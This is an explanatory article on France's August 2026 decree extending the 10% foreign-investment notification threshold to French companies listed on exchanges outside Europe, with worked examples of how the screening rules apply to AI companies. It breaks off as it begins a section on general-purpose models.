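# France's August 2026 foreign investment screening decree and what it means for AI companies

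## How France screens foreign investment

France requires foreign investors to get the economy minister's approval before they take certain stakes in companies whose work touches national security. Decree No. 2026-718, published with a ministerial order on 2 August 2026 and effective from 17 August, tightened the rules for French companies listed on certain stock exchanges outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), such as Nasdaq or the London Stock Exchange. Investors from outside that area must now notify the ministry before crossing 10% of the votes in such a company if its work is sensitive. The threshold was previously 25%. The aim is to guard against "opportunistic non-European shareholdings", according to a statement from the prime minister's office that Joubioux (2026) reports in *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms*.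 The decree changed which stock exchanges count for the 10% rule, as Goubeaux, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Skadden, explain in *France Tightens FDI Control for French Companies Listed Outside the EU*. AI research was already on the list of sensitive activities, although the headline of *Défense, cybersécurité, IA* (2026), from the French financial site Boursorama, placed AI among the fields in which France was extending its controls.

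### Why a state looks at who is buying

Foreign investment screening is a government's power to examine, set conditions on, or block foreign purchases of companies on security grounds. Governments screen these purchases because an owner can read a company's research and data, choose who runs it, move its laboratory or factory abroad, and stop supplying certain customers. Owners normally have the right to do all of this, but it becomes a matter for the state when the customer is the army or the electricity grid, or when a rival power would want the research.

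Jolivet and de Lépinau (2025), two members of the National Assembly, assessed the French controls in *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*. They worry most about buyers who seek the intellectual property of strategic companies and research centres, or control of their capital. They also want screening to prevent sales that lead to an unforeseen relocation or a break in supply, especially during a crisis. Much depends on the buyer's plans. Benoît Laroche de Roussane, who heads the defence industry department of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French arms procurement agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026 that a buyer who plans to develop the company in France is a different case from one who plans to keep the intellectual property and produce elsewhere (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2026).

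The French system covers some minority stakes as well as takeovers, because a buyer can influence a company without owning a majority. When a listed company's shares are spread among thousands of holders, few of whom vote, a 10 or 15% stake can have a large effect on decisions at the annual meeting.

Nobody outside the administration can easily judge how large the danger is. The economy ministry's economic security service, known as SISSE, told Jolivet and de Lépinau that it had coordinated the handling of 750 alerts in 2024, up from about 340 in 2020. Half of the threats concerned the purchase of a company or a stake in one, and 30 to 40% concerned the knowledge, know-how or sensitive data of strategic companies. But an alert is only a warning, and the number of alerts depends partly on how hard officials look for threats.

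France also wants to attract foreign investment. It drew 1,025 foreign investment projects in 2024, more than any other European country for the sixth year running, according to a survey by the consultancy EY that the two deputies cite. Nearly half of the money that investors announced at the government's 2024 investment summit was for AI and quantum computing. If the government refuses a buyer, a company that can't find a French or European one may fail. So the law allows foreign investment by default and requires approval only as an exception.

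### An exception to free investment

Under Article L. 151-1 of the Monetary and Financial Code, financial relations between France and other countries are free as a general rule. Article L. 151-3 makes an exception by requiring the economy minister's prior approval for foreign investment in certain activities in France. These are activities that take part, "even occasionally", in the exercise of public authority, activities that could harm public order, public security or the interests of national defence, and the research, production or sale of arms and explosives.

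The exception dates from a law of 28 December 1966, which freed France's financial dealings with the rest of the world but kept a special examination for certain foreign investments in the name of national interests. The approval regime now in Article L. 151-3 comes from a law of 9 December 2004, as the law firm CMS notes in *Autorisation préalable aux investissements étrangers*. Governments have since lengthened the list of activities covered several times.

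European law limits how far France's screening rules can go. EU treaties protect the free movement of capital and the freedom to set up a business in another member state, and screening restricts both. The Conseil d'État's *Fiche 20. Protection des intérêts stratégiques dans les entreprises*, a guide by France's highest administrative court, describes a case that the French government lost on these grounds in 2000. French rules at the time required prior approval for any direct foreign investment that might threaten public order or public security, without specifying further. The European Court of Justice held that investors could not tell from this wording when they needed approval, which breached the principle of legal certainty. The Court added that a state may invoke public security only against a real and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and never for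 purely economic ends.

Two features of today's system address that judgment. The code lists the activities it covers, so investors can look them up. The minister also needs a security reason to intervene, so wanting to keep a profitable company under French ownership is not enough.

### Is the investor foreign?

An investor needs approval only when three conditions are met: the investor is foreign, the transaction is of a covered kind, and the company carries out a sensitive activity in France.

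"Foreign" has a wide meaning here. It takes in

- any person who is not a French national;
- a French national whose tax home is outside France;
- any company or other entity under foreign law;
- a French entity that any of these controls.

A German carmaker therefore counts as a foreign investor, just as a Chinese one does. Whether an investor is European matters only later, in deciding which transactions are covered.

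The buyer is typically a company created for the deal and owned by a holding company, which has an owner of its own. French law treats every person and entity in this chain of control as an investor, and one foreign link makes the purchase foreign. For example, if a French family living in Lyon controls a Luxembourg holding company, and that holding company controls a French company that buys a Paris software firm, the purchase is foreign because the holding company is.

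By contrast, a company counts as European only if its entire chain of control lies within the EU and the EEA. If an American corporation replaced the Lyon family, the buyer would be a non-European investor and would face the stricter rules on minority stakes. British and Swiss investors also count as non-European under these rules.

The definition has no separate category for investment funds. A fund formed under foreign law, such as that of Delaware or Luxembourg, is foreign, and a French fund is foreign if a foreign person or entity controls it. Sales between funds run by the same manager are harder to classify. Private-equity managers sometimes keep a company for longer by selling it from one of their funds to a newer one, called a continuation fund, so the legal owner changes but the same people stay in charge. According to the law firm Dechert's survey, *2026 FDI and National Security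 Review* (2026), the July 2025 guidelines from the Treasury, the part of the economy ministry that handles the files, clarified when such a sale can count as a reorganisation within a single group, which needs no approval.

### Is the transaction covered?

The code lists four kinds of transaction. Two apply to all foreign investors. The other two depend on the investor's share of the votes and apply only to non-European investors.

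| Transaction | Investor from the EU or EEA | Non-European investor |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of a French company, or of a foreign company's registered establishment in France | Approval | Approval |
| Buying all or part of a branch of business of a French company | Approval | Approval |
| Crossing 25% of the votes in a French company | Not covered | Approval |
| Crossing 10% of the votes in a French company listed on a regulated market | Not covered | Notification, after which the minister may demand a full application |

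Under the French Commercial Code, an investor can control a company with well under half of its shares. It has control if it holds a majority of the votes, alone or through an agreement with other shareholders, if its votes in practice decide the outcome of general meetings, or if it can appoint and dismiss most of the board. The law presumes control when an investor has more than 40% of the votes and nobody else has a larger share. A European buyer can therefore need approval for a minority stake that gives it control. Until a decree of December 2023 added the rule on establishments, a foreign group could buy another foreign company's French branch without screening, because the branch was not a French company.

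Buying a branch of business means buying part of a company's operations but not the company itself. For example, a buyer who takes over a product line, with its engineers and patents, gets the technology without acquiring any shares. If the rules did not cover this second category, investors could easily avoid the first.

The 10% and 25% voting-rights thresholds concern investors who buy influence short of control. The state counts votes that an investor holds directly or through other companies, alone or "in concert" (under an understanding with other shareholders), so splitting a stake among friendly buyers does not avoid the thresholds. Certain financial instruments and agreements that give access to shares or votes also count, according to Jones Day's *France Expands 10% FDI Threshold to Foreign Listings* (2026). An investor with permission to cross 10% must file again to cross 25%. The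 10% threshold applies only to companies on a regulated market, a stock exchange with a defined legal status, and the August 2026 decree settled which exchanges have that status for this purpose.

The difference between the thresholds matters considerably for young AI companies, most of which are unlisted. If a French start-up's research counts as sensitive, an American fund can buy 15% of its votes without approval, provided the deal does not give the fund control in some other way. The fund needs approval to buy 30%. A German fund whose direct and indirect owners are all European needs approval for the same 30% only if it takes control.

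Some foreign investments in France are not screened. A foreign company that opens a new laboratory or factory there needs no approval under these rules, because it isn't acquiring anything. In 2025, Jolivet and de Lépinau proposed screening such sites, along with deals that give an investor decisive influence without legal control. An investor that already controls a company can also generally buy more of it without approval, unless the deal would move a sensitive activity abroad or prevent the investor from keeping promises it made to obtain an earlier approval.

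### Is the activity sensitive?

The third question is what the company does in France. Sensitive activities fall into three groups: defence and security; essential infrastructure and supplies; and research and development in certain critical technologies, including AI, when it is intended for use in one of the first two groups.

A company's size and main line of business do not determine whether a foreign investment in it is screened. LMB Aerospace, a firm of seventy employees in the Corrèze, makes fans and electric motors for Rafale fighter jets and nuclear submarines, and its sale to the American group Loar led to the parliamentary inquiry's hearing in February 2026. Such firms may not think of themselves as arms makers. The DGA counts about 4,500 companies in the supply chains of French weapons, and two thirds of them earn less than a tenth of their revenue from defence. A civilian software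 company with one military customer may be in the same position. Before any deal, either the investor or the French company can ask the minister whether the activity is on the list.

### Who decides

The investor files the application with the Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor), where a dedicated office, the *bureau du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*, runs the procedure. The office considers the three questions, asks the investor and the French company further questions, and prepares the minister's decision.

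The office has no specialists in fields such as submarines, vaccines and machine learning, so it consults an interministerial committee that has existed informally since 1966. The committee brings together about thirty officials from the ministries and agencies that know the sectors concerned, including the DGA and the national cybersecurity agency. The office sends each application to those with the relevant expertise, who advise on whether the activity is sensitive and whether the state should attach conditions to its approval.

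The DGA's role is the best documented. It received 157 files in 2025 and passed them to eight teams, each covering one branch of the arms industry. Their experts ask large manufacturers, such as Dassault or Thales, whether they could replace the target company's product. The manufacturers tend to reply that this would be difficult. Laroche de Roussane told the inquiry that his staff then press them to find out whether the obstacle is technical or whether a substitute would only take time and money.

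Other ministries have far fewer people for the task. The research ministry's security service, which the Treasury consults on civilian research and development, handled about fifty files in 2024 with a fifth of one full-time post. It is likely to handle the files of AI companies without military customers. The service can call on universities, public laboratories and technology-transfer companies that know the firm, but a fifth of a post is still very little for a field that changes as fast as AI.

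None of this advice binds the Treasury, which makes its own proposal to the economy minister. Officials told Jolivet and de Lépinau that open disagreement is rare. The minister then either finds that the deal falls outside the rules, approves it, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The investor can challenge the decision in the Paris administrative court. If the minister sets conditions, SISSE coordinates the ministries that check whether the investor meets them, except in defence, where the DGA checks compliance itself.

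## What the August 2026 decree changed

The 10% threshold applies to French companies listed on a "regulated market", a term the screening rules did not define until August 2026. Decree No. 2026-718 and the ministerial order published with it define the term to include stock exchanges outside Europe, so more companies now fall under the threshold. Goubeaux and colleagues point out that the decree and order did not change the percentages.

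The government adopted the decree and the ministerial order on 30 July 2026 and published them on 2 August, and they took effect on 17 August. Boursorama's *La France renforce le contrôle des prises de participation* (2026) describes the decree as a *décret en Conseil d'État*, which the government can issue only after asking the Conseil d'État for its opinion. The ministerial order, which needs no such opinion, names six of the newly covered exchanges, so the minister could probably add a seventh without much delay. The new texts also require investors to disclose more in the notification they send before crossing 10%.

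### From a third of the votes to a tenth

Until 2020, a non-European investor needed approval to cross 33.33% of a French company's capital or voting rights. Decree No. 2019-1590 of 31 December 2019 lowered the threshold to 25%, and only voting rights have counted toward it since.

A few months later the pandemic began, and the government feared that foreign buyers would take advantage of weakened companies. Decree No. 2020-892 set a temporary threshold of 10% for companies on a regulated market, starting on 23 July 2020. The government extended it to the end of 2021 and then to the end of 2022 (Option Finance, 2022). It then announced a third extension, to the end of 2023, this time citing the energy crisis (Ministère de l'Économie, *Prorogation en 2023 de la mesure d'abaissement temporaire du seuil*, 2022). *Décret no 2023-1293 du 28 décembre 2023* (Ministère de l'Économie, 2023) made the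 rule permanent on 1 January 2024 by adding it to the code's definition of a foreign investment.

| In force from | Decree | Threshold for non-European investors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | No. 2019-1590 | 25% of the votes in any French company |
| July 2020 | No. 2020-892 | 10% for companies on a regulated market, as a temporary measure; 25% for the rest |
| January 2024 | No. 2023-1293 | The same thresholds, made permanent |
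| August 2026 | No. 2026-718 | 10% also for companies on most major exchanges outside Europe; 25% for the rest |

Even people who follow the subject have lost track of these changes. In *Contrôle des IDE*, a written question to the economy minister, the deputy Jean-Louis Thiériot asked why France still had a 25% threshold when Germany's was 10%. The National Assembly published the question on 29 September 2020, two months after France's temporary 10% rule had taken effect. Thiériot cited the article of the code that defines foreign investments, which still gave only the 25% figure, while the temporary rule was in a separate decree. French Business Law's unofficial English translation of the article as it read before 2024 does not mention 10%.

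The minister replied in August 2021 that the lower threshold already existed. It covered only listed companies, because their ownership is more widely spread. The government kept the threshold at 25% for unlisted companies because they usually have a few large shareholders, which leaves a newcomer with a 12% stake much less influence.

### The gap for companies listed abroad

The threshold for French companies listed in New York stayed at 25% because of how the Treasury interpreted two words. The reasoning for the 10% threshold applied to them too, since their shares are as widely spread as those of companies listed in Paris and an investor with 12% has as much influence.

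The 2023 decree applied the 10% threshold to French companies "whose shares are admitted to trading on a regulated market", without specifying where the market had to be. The Treasury interpreted the term in its guidelines, first issued in 2022, to mean regulated markets in France, elsewhere in the EU and in the EEA, as the law firm Jeantet (2022) noted. This matched the normal usage in EU financial law, where a regulated market is one that a member state has authorised under EU rules, which excludes all American exchanges.

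A non-European investor could therefore buy 24% of the votes in a French company listed only on Nasdaq without telling the Treasury, as long as the stake did not bring control. The same investor had to notify the ministry before crossing 10% of the votes in a company listed on the main market in Paris. The 10% threshold already applied to companies listed in both places, since a European listing was enough.

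The official summaries made the gap hard to see. A flow chart from the Direction générale du Trésor gave the threshold as 25% for unlisted companies and 10% for companies listed on a regulated market. A French company listed only in New York fitted neither description. Investors had to check the guidelines to learn that the Treasury treated such a company as unlisted.

The guidelines do not have the force of law, as Jeantet also noted. The Direction générale du Trésor (2025) presents them as a teaching tool to help investors apply the rules. The Treasury could perhaps have closed the gap by rewriting them, but investors would then have had to rely on a non-binding text that gave a familiar term an unusual meaning. France had already lost a case in 2000 because investors could not tell from its rules when they needed approval. A decree that lists exchanges carries much less of that risk.

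### The exchanges that now count

Three groups of exchanges count as regulated markets for the 10% threshold.

| Group | Exchanges | How an exchange gets in |
|---|---|---|
| European | Regulated markets in the EU and the EEA | It appears on the list kept by the European Securities and Markets Authority |
| Recognised by the European Commission | Exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia | An equivalence decision covers it |
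| Named by France | London Stock Exchange, SIX Swiss Exchange, Toronto Stock Exchange, Singapore Exchange, Japan Exchange Group, Korea Exchange | The ministerial order names it |

An equivalence decision is a ruling by the European Commission that a foreign country supervises its exchanges to a standard comparable with the EU's. Three are in force for this purpose, according to Goubeaux and colleagues. The decision on the United States lists exchanges registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including those that the Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange groups operate. Jones Day is slightly more cautious, writing that the major American exchanges "should" now be covered.

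The order names exchanges in countries without an equivalence decision. Switzerland once had one, but the Commission let it lapse in 2019, which probably explains why SIX is on the French list.

The United States is by far the most important country for French technology companies that list abroad, but this drafting covers its exchanges only because of a Commission decision. The Commission made that decision so that European investment firms could trade certain shares on American exchanges, and French national security played no part in it. If the Commission withdrew it, a French company listed only on Nasdaq would apparently go back to the 25% threshold until the minister added American exchanges to the order. A new equivalence decision for another country would also seem to extend French screening without any action by France.

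Jones Day says the result covers "almost all regulated markets". The exceptions include the stock exchanges of mainland China and India, which are in none of the three groups, so a French company listed only in Shanghai or Mumbai would remain at 25%.

It is still unclear, for example, whether AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, counts. AIM is not a regulated market under British law, and the name of the exchange alone does not settle the question. Goubeaux and colleagues expect the Treasury to give more guidance in the next version of its guidelines.

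### What stayed the same

The decree did not change the rules for unlisted companies or for companies listed only on Euronext Growth, a market for smaller companies run by the operator of the Paris stock exchange. Euronext Growth is not a regulated market, and companies choose it partly for its lighter obligations. The Treasury's guidelines left such companies at the 25% threshold, where they remain. A company that is also listed on Nasdaq has moved to the 10% threshold, because the decree extended that threshold to Nasdaq listings.

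European investors are still exempt from both thresholds, and the list of sensitive activities is unchanged. AI was already on that list. *French Authorities Release 2025 Annual Report and Update Guidelines on FDI Rules* (Goubeaux, Bine and colleagues, 2025), published ten months before the decree, lists AI among the critical technologies, along with semiconductors, robotics, quantum technologies and six others.

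### How the reports went wrong

The threshold fell from 25% to 10% only for companies listed outside the European Union, but many readers will have got a different impression from the news. Joubioux began a Euronews report by writing that the ministry used to have a say when a foreign company bought 25% of "a French business", and that the threshold was now 10%. That opening suggests the change covered every company in France. Joubioux gave the correct scope further down, in a quote from Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu.

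Dominique Patton wrote in *France tightens oversight of foreign investment to protect national security* (Reuters, 2 August 2026) that purchases of 10% or more would now require authorisation whether the company was listed in France or abroad. This is close to the current rule, but an investor crossing 10% must first file a notification, and a full application only if the minister asks for one. Patton also wrote that screening previously applied at 25%, but the threshold for companies on the main Paris market had been 10% since July 2020. The report referred to 10% of the shares, whereas the law counts votes.

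This mistake is easy to make because Lecornu's statement was about companies listed outside the EU and had no reason to mention those listed in Paris, whose threshold was staying the same. A reader who did not know about the 2020 rule could easily assume that Paris-listed companies had also been at 25%. Patton also attributed to the decree a sentence about lowering the threshold that Joubioux attributes to the prime minister's office. A press statement can correctly say that the threshold is falling to 10% for a certain group of companies, but the decree made that change by defining a term.

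The idea that AI was newly covered comes instead from the Boursorama headline, which named AI alongside defence and cybersecurity. The headline is defensible, since the wider 10% rule applies to companies in those fields, among others, but a reader could easily think the fields themselves were new.

The government's wording may have added to the confusion, because it repeated earlier announcements almost word for word. The prime minister's office said in 2026 that the aim was to continue protecting the companies and technologies key to the country's security. The same phrase opens *Renforcement du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2023), the Ministère de l'Économie's press release on the decree that made the 10% rule permanent. That decree did lengthen the list of sensitive activities, adding the extraction and processing of critical raw materials, and the government added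 research in photonics and low-carbon energy at the same time. Someone who remembered the 2023 reform could well have expected the 2026 one to lengthen the list too.

These errors matter most to young AI companies. An unlisted start-up usually doesn't need the minister's permission to sell a 12% stake to an American fund, but its founders might think it does if they read that the threshold was now 10%.

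### How to count the votes

An investor crosses a threshold when its percentage of the votes exceeds it. In many French companies, this differs from its percentage of the capital because French law allows double votes for shares held in the same name for at least two years.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its founders hold 30 million of them with double votes. The founders have 60 million votes and everyone else has 70 million, for a total of 130 million. A fund that buys 12 million ordinary shares owns 12% of the capital but has only 9.2% of the votes, so it stays below 10%. If the founders then sell their shares, the double votes disappear and the total falls to 100 million. The fund now has 12% of the votes without having bought any more shares. An investor close to a threshold therefore has to watch what the other shareholders do.

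The law adds together the votes of investors who act in concert. Under the Treasury's 2022 guidelines, two investors act in concert if they agree before a general meeting on what it should decide, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish legal commentary. Two American funds with 6% each would therefore cross the threshold, with 12% between them, if they agreed beforehand to vote together, but would count separately if they merely happened to vote the same way.

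Indirect holdings count as well. The Treasury's guidelines of July 2025, which Goubeaux and colleagues described that year, deal with two situations:

- The investor takes control of a company that itself holds more than 10% or 25% of the votes in a French company. The investor has then crossed that threshold in the French company.
- The investor crosses 10% or 25% in a company that controls a French company. The investor has then crossed the same threshold in the French company.

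The investor does not multiply the percentages in either situation. Suppose a fund buys 12% of an American group that holds 60% of a French company listed on Nasdaq. For screening purposes, the fund has crossed 10% of the French company, even though the two stakes multiply to 7.2%, because it has crossed 10% of the group and the group controls the French company.

### Five purchases

The decree's effect is easiest to see in an example where only the place of listing or the buyer changes. Suppose a French company develops AI for electricity grid operators, and its research is a sensitive activity. The company has 100 million shares with one vote each. An investor holds 8 million and wants to buy 4 million more, which would raise its share of the votes from 8% to 12% but would not give it control of the company.

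| Purchase | Before 17 August 2026 | Since 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American fund buys; the company is listed only on Nasdaq | No filing | Notification before crossing 10% |
| An American fund buys; the company is unlisted | No filing | No filing |
| An American fund buys; the company is listed only on Euronext Growth | No filing | No filing |
| A German investor buys; the company is listed only on Nasdaq | No filing | No filing |
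| An American fund buys the same stake in an American parent company, which owns the unlisted French company | No filing | No filing |

If the company is listed only on Nasdaq, the American fund must notify the ministry before it crosses 10%, and it may go ahead if the minister does not ask for a full application within ten business days. It would need to apply separately to cross 25%. The Treasury's 2022 guidelines exempted investors that already had permission to cross 10% from this second application, but the 2025 version withdrew the exemption.

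The rule applies when an investor crosses 10%. On that wording, a fund that reached 12% before 17 August could go to 20% without a notification, because it has already crossed the threshold.

French companies usually list in the United States through American depositary shares, which are certificates that a bank issues against the ordinary shares it holds. An investor would be unwise to assume that the code does not cover a company with only depositary shares on Nasdaq. A lawyer might argue this because the code refers to companies whose shares are admitted to trading, but that reading would exclude many of the companies for which the government wrote the decree.

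Another limit is that both thresholds apply only to companies under French law. Criteo, a Paris-based advertising technology company that listed on Nasdaq in 2013 and has no listing in France, announced plans in October 2025 to become a Luxembourg company. Investors in the Luxembourg company would be screened only through any French subsidiaries it still had. Advertising is not an obvious sensitive activity, but an AI company could make the same move.

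If the company is unlisted, the American fund can go to 12%, or as high as 25%, without approval. The main risk is that its contract gives it joint control, which requires approval at any percentage. Venture capital funds often ask for a veto over important decisions, and under the 2022 guidelines, vetoes over the budget, the business plan or the choice of managers can be signs of joint control.

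The decree would matter to Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of AI models, if it went public. Mistral was unlisted in September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced that it was investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. Neither threshold applied to ASML because it is a European investor, and an American investor with the same stake would have been below the 25% threshold for unlisted companies. Before August 2026, Mistral could have kept the 25% threshold by listing only in New York, but a Nasdaq listing now brings the same 10% threshold as one on the main Paris market.

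If the company is listed only on Euronext Growth, the American fund needs no approval until it crosses 25% or takes control. The company's shares may be as widely held as those of a company on the main market, so the minister's 2021 argument seems to apply here too. But the government left these companies out in both 2023 and 2026.

The German investor does not have to notify the ministry of a 12% stake, provided that its whole chain of control is European. The French Treasury's *Foreign Investment Screening in France* (2025) treats a buyer as non-European if a German and an American company control it jointly. An individual German citizen is exempt only if they also live in the EU or the EEA, so one who lives in Zurich must notify the ministry, as the American fund must.

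If the fund buys 12% of the French company's American parent, it also indirectly crosses 10% of the French company under the Treasury's guidelines, because the parent controls that company. But the 10% threshold applies only if the French company's own shares are on a regulated market, and here only the parent's are. The fund should therefore have nothing to file at 12%. If it went on to cross 25% of the parent, it would need the French minister's approval, even though both the fund and the parent are American.

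## Which AI companies the rules cover

The voting-rights thresholds apply only if the French company carries out a sensitive activity. AI research has been on the list of sensitive activities since January 2019, if it is intended for use in defence, security or an essential service such as energy or health care. Selling or using AI is not in itself a listed activity, but a company that sells AI to the army or a grid operator can still fall under the rules because of what its product does and who depends on it.

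Whether the rules cover an AI company therefore depends on what its work is for. That purpose is obvious for software that identifies tanks in satellite photographs, but much less obvious for a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, because its developer can't know in advance everything customers will do with it.

### When AI joined the list

Bruno Le Maire, then economy minister, announced on 15 January 2018 that France was extending screening to AI and data storage. He said an open market did not mean "pillaging our technologies, expertise and skills", according to Agence Europe's *France extends its controls on foreign investments in strategic sectors to digital*. The government made the change in Decree No. 2018-1057, published on 1 December 2018. From 1 January 2019, screening covered research and development in AI and four other technologies, as well as companies that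 host certain sensitive data (Ministère de l'Économie, 2019).

The only research fields new in 2020 were energy storage and quantum technologies, according to White & Case's *New expansion and clarification of foreign direct investments control regime in France* (2020), although some accounts date the change to that year. The French Treasury credits a law of May 2019 and Decree No. 2019-1590 with bringing research in critical technologies under screening, and McDermott's *French Decree* counts AI among the sectors the decree added. The decree rewrote the list of sectors and moved the technologies into a separate ministerial order of 31 December 2019, which the minister can amend without a new decree. Both texts took effect on 1 April 2020.

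| In force from | Technologies added | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | AI, cybersecurity, robotics, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), semiconductors | Decree No. 2018-1057 |
| 1 April 2020 | Quantum technologies, energy storage | Decree No. 2019-1590 and the order of 31 December 2019 |
| Late April 2020 | Biotechnologies | Order of 27 April 2020 |
| January 2022 | Renewable energy technologies | Order of 10 September 2021 |
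| January 2024 | Photonics; low-carbon energy technologies, in place of renewable ones | Order of 28 December 2023 |

The French Treasury mentions only two amendments to the 2019 order, both shown in the table. It omits the September 2021 amendment, which Rimon's *Foreign Investment Control in France* describes. The entry for AI contains only the words "l'intelligence artificielle".

### Three families of sensitive activity

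Article R. 151-3 of the Monetary and Financial Code divides sensitive activities into three categories, and an AI company's activities can fall into any of them.

Some activities are sensitive by nature, so the Treasury does not have to show that they are important. They include work on weapons and war material, cryptology, equipment for intercepting communications, and, less predictably, gambling outside casinos. Four entries in this family matter most to AI companies:

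- holding national defence secrets;
- supplying the defence ministry, directly or as a subcontractor, with goods or services connected with weapons, defence secrets, cryptology or the most tightly controlled dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses);
- securing the computer systems of an "operator of vital importance", a body that the state regards as indispensable to the country;
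- processing, transmitting or storing data whose disclosure could harm another sensitive activity.

A second family covers infrastructure, goods and services that are essential to the country. Its fields are energy, water, transport, space, telecoms, policing and civil security, sites of vital importance, public health, food security, the political press and critical raw materials. A company in one of these fields is covered only if its contribution is essential, which officials decide using a "sensitivity test" set out in the Direction générale du Trésor's guidelines for investors, *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2025). They look at the company's customers, its know-how, how specialised its products are, what they are used for, how dangerous the work is, and whether another supplier could take over. An AI system that balances supply and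 demand on the national grid could well pass the test, while one that writes a power company's newsletters would not.

The remaining family of activities is research and development in the critical technologies or on dual-use goods from a longer European list. The French Treasury says the government added it to cover work that is too immature to count as an essential service but involves know-how that already matters to national interests. The guidelines apply it to early research, before a product reaches industrial production. Once a product is in use in a sensitive field, the other two families apply.

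### What makes AI work sensitive

AI research is sensitive only if it is "intended to be implemented in one of the activities mentioned in I or II", according to French Business Law's translation, *Article R151-3 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*. Parts I and II list activities that are sensitive by nature and activities that are essential. The company must therefore do AI research and development, and the research must be intended for use in one of those activities.

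A shop that uses AI to forecast demand meets neither condition. A reseller of another company's AI software doesn't meet them either, because it does no research. According to McDermott's *Foreign investment in France*, the entry for critical technologies currently covers research and development but not production, though the revised EU screening regulation will add production. A company that only sells finished AI products could still fall under the other two families, which have no research condition.

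The article defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "research and development". Jeantet's *FDI screening and equity financings of French growth companies* (March 2023) points out that the Treasury's 2022 guidelines did not define AI either, although a very wide range of software includes it. The 2025 edition names 34 critical raw materials, from antimony to vanadium, but on AI it only reproduces the ministerial list. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Foreign Investment Control in France News Update from Summer 2025* (2025) highlights changes on investment funds, raw materials, photonics and the contents of applications, but none on AI. So it is hard to say, for example, whether a company does AI research when it trains somebody else's model a little further on its own data (fine-tuning).

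The Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) interprets the required link to a sensitive use broadly. The code requires the research to be intended (*destinée*) for a sensitive activity. In its guidelines, the Treasury also covers research that is *likely* to be intended for such an activity, which it judges by the research's "possible future applications". Its FAQ, *Contrôle des Investissements Étrangers en France* (2025), likewise refers to research that may find a future application in a strategic activity.

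"Intended" suggests a purpose that somebody has, while a possible application may be one the company has never considered. The French Treasury gives two examples: semiconductor research for use in making war material, and biotechnology that could meet an unmet medical need. These don't show how far the Treasury would go in counting possible applications, because an official can name the use in both. It gives no example for AI.

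The guidelines have no legal force, so a court would start from the word "intended". That is little help to an investor, because the minister decides first and a lawsuit could outlast the deal. Dechert notes that the screening office may also depart from its guidelines for reasons of public interest.

### What the Treasury leaves out

In its report on 2025, the Treasury named several kinds of software business that should in principle fall outside the rules. Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, an analysis that the French law firm published in October 2026, gives the following list:

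- software for training, human resources, payroll, managing customer relations or the liberal professions, provided that the company has no customer in a regulated sector and does not host, store or transmit data;
- purely recreational or advertising software;
- software activity limited to after-sales service or to marketing within a corporate group;
- data centres that only rent out space for customers' machines, known as colocation.

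Most business software now runs on servers that the supplier owns or rents, so nearly every supplier stores and transmits customer data. Read literally, Gide's version of the data condition would therefore let few companies qualify for the payroll and HR software exclusion. McDermott reports a looser condition for HR software, under which the company must not provide *dedicated* hosting or storage, including dedicated cloud storage. A start-up that keeps all its customers' data on a shared commercial cloud might meet McDermott's condition but not Gide's.

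An investor in a company that fails one of these conditions still needs approval only if the company's activity belongs to one of the three families. According to McDermott, despite the exclusions for after-sales service and colocation, the rules can cover after-sales or intra-group software if it contains certain encryption or interception features, and colocation if the data centre's customers are particularly sensitive.

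### Five AI companies

In each example below, an American fund wants to buy the whole company, so the only open question is whether the company's activity is sensitive.

| Company | Sensitive by nature? | Essential service? | Research for a sensitive use? | Does the fund need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of military image-analysis software | Yes | No need to ask | No need to ask | Yes |
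| Developer of general-purpose models with a defence contract | Yes, for most defence contracts | Possibly | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Start-up selling a recruitment chatbot | No, with ordinary customers | No | No | Probably not |
| Cloud provider renting out AI chips | Only if it handles sensitive data | Only if essential services rely on it | No | It depends on the customers |
| The same model developer without a defence contract | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain |

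The rules clearly cover makers of military software, even those that do no research, because work on war material is sensitive by nature. The Treasury has little doubt that a direct supplier of the big defence companies knows what its products are for, though a subcontractor far down the supply chain may not know that its image-recognition component ends up in a drone.

A defence contract does not necessarily bring a general-purpose AI developer under the rules. The code covers contracts connected with weapons, defence secrets, cryptology or tightly controlled dual-use goods. If the ministry buys an assistant that helps officials draft routine letters, the contract arguably concerns none of these. If the company adapts its model to work with classified documents and holds some of them, it becomes a holder of defence secrets. If its researchers adapt the model to plan missions or guide drones,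 they are doing AI research for a military use. A substantial defence contract would probably meet at least one of these grounds, which is enough to make the purchase of the whole company subject to approval.

Recruitment is on neither the list of activities sensitive by nature nor the list of essential services. The chatbot start-up may do no AI research if it builds its product on another company's model, and if it trains its own, that research is for hiring staff. The fund's lawyers would still want a list of the start-up's customers. A chatbot that interviews candidates for an arms manufacturer or a nuclear plant collects information about who works there and what they do, and disclosing that information could harm a sensitive activity.

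The cloud provider does no AI research either, assuming it only rents out machines. It can't rely on the exclusion for colocation, because a colocation centre supplies space for its customers' own computers, whereas this company owns the chips that process its customers' data. The provider may well be storing data whose disclosure would harm national defence if a missile manufacturer trains a model there, but probably not if its customers are film studios and online shops. A provider might also be essential in its own right if hospitals or telecoms operators relied on its servers and could not easily move.

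A provider may be unable to check whether a customer makes its work sensitive, because the list of operators of vital importance is a defence secret. According to the Treasury's guidelines, the state cannot confirm or deny whether a given customer is on it. The provider can find out only by asking the minister to rule on the activity as a whole.

### General-purpose models

The developer with no defence contract clearly does AI research, but nobody can say in advance whether that research is intended for a sensitive activity.

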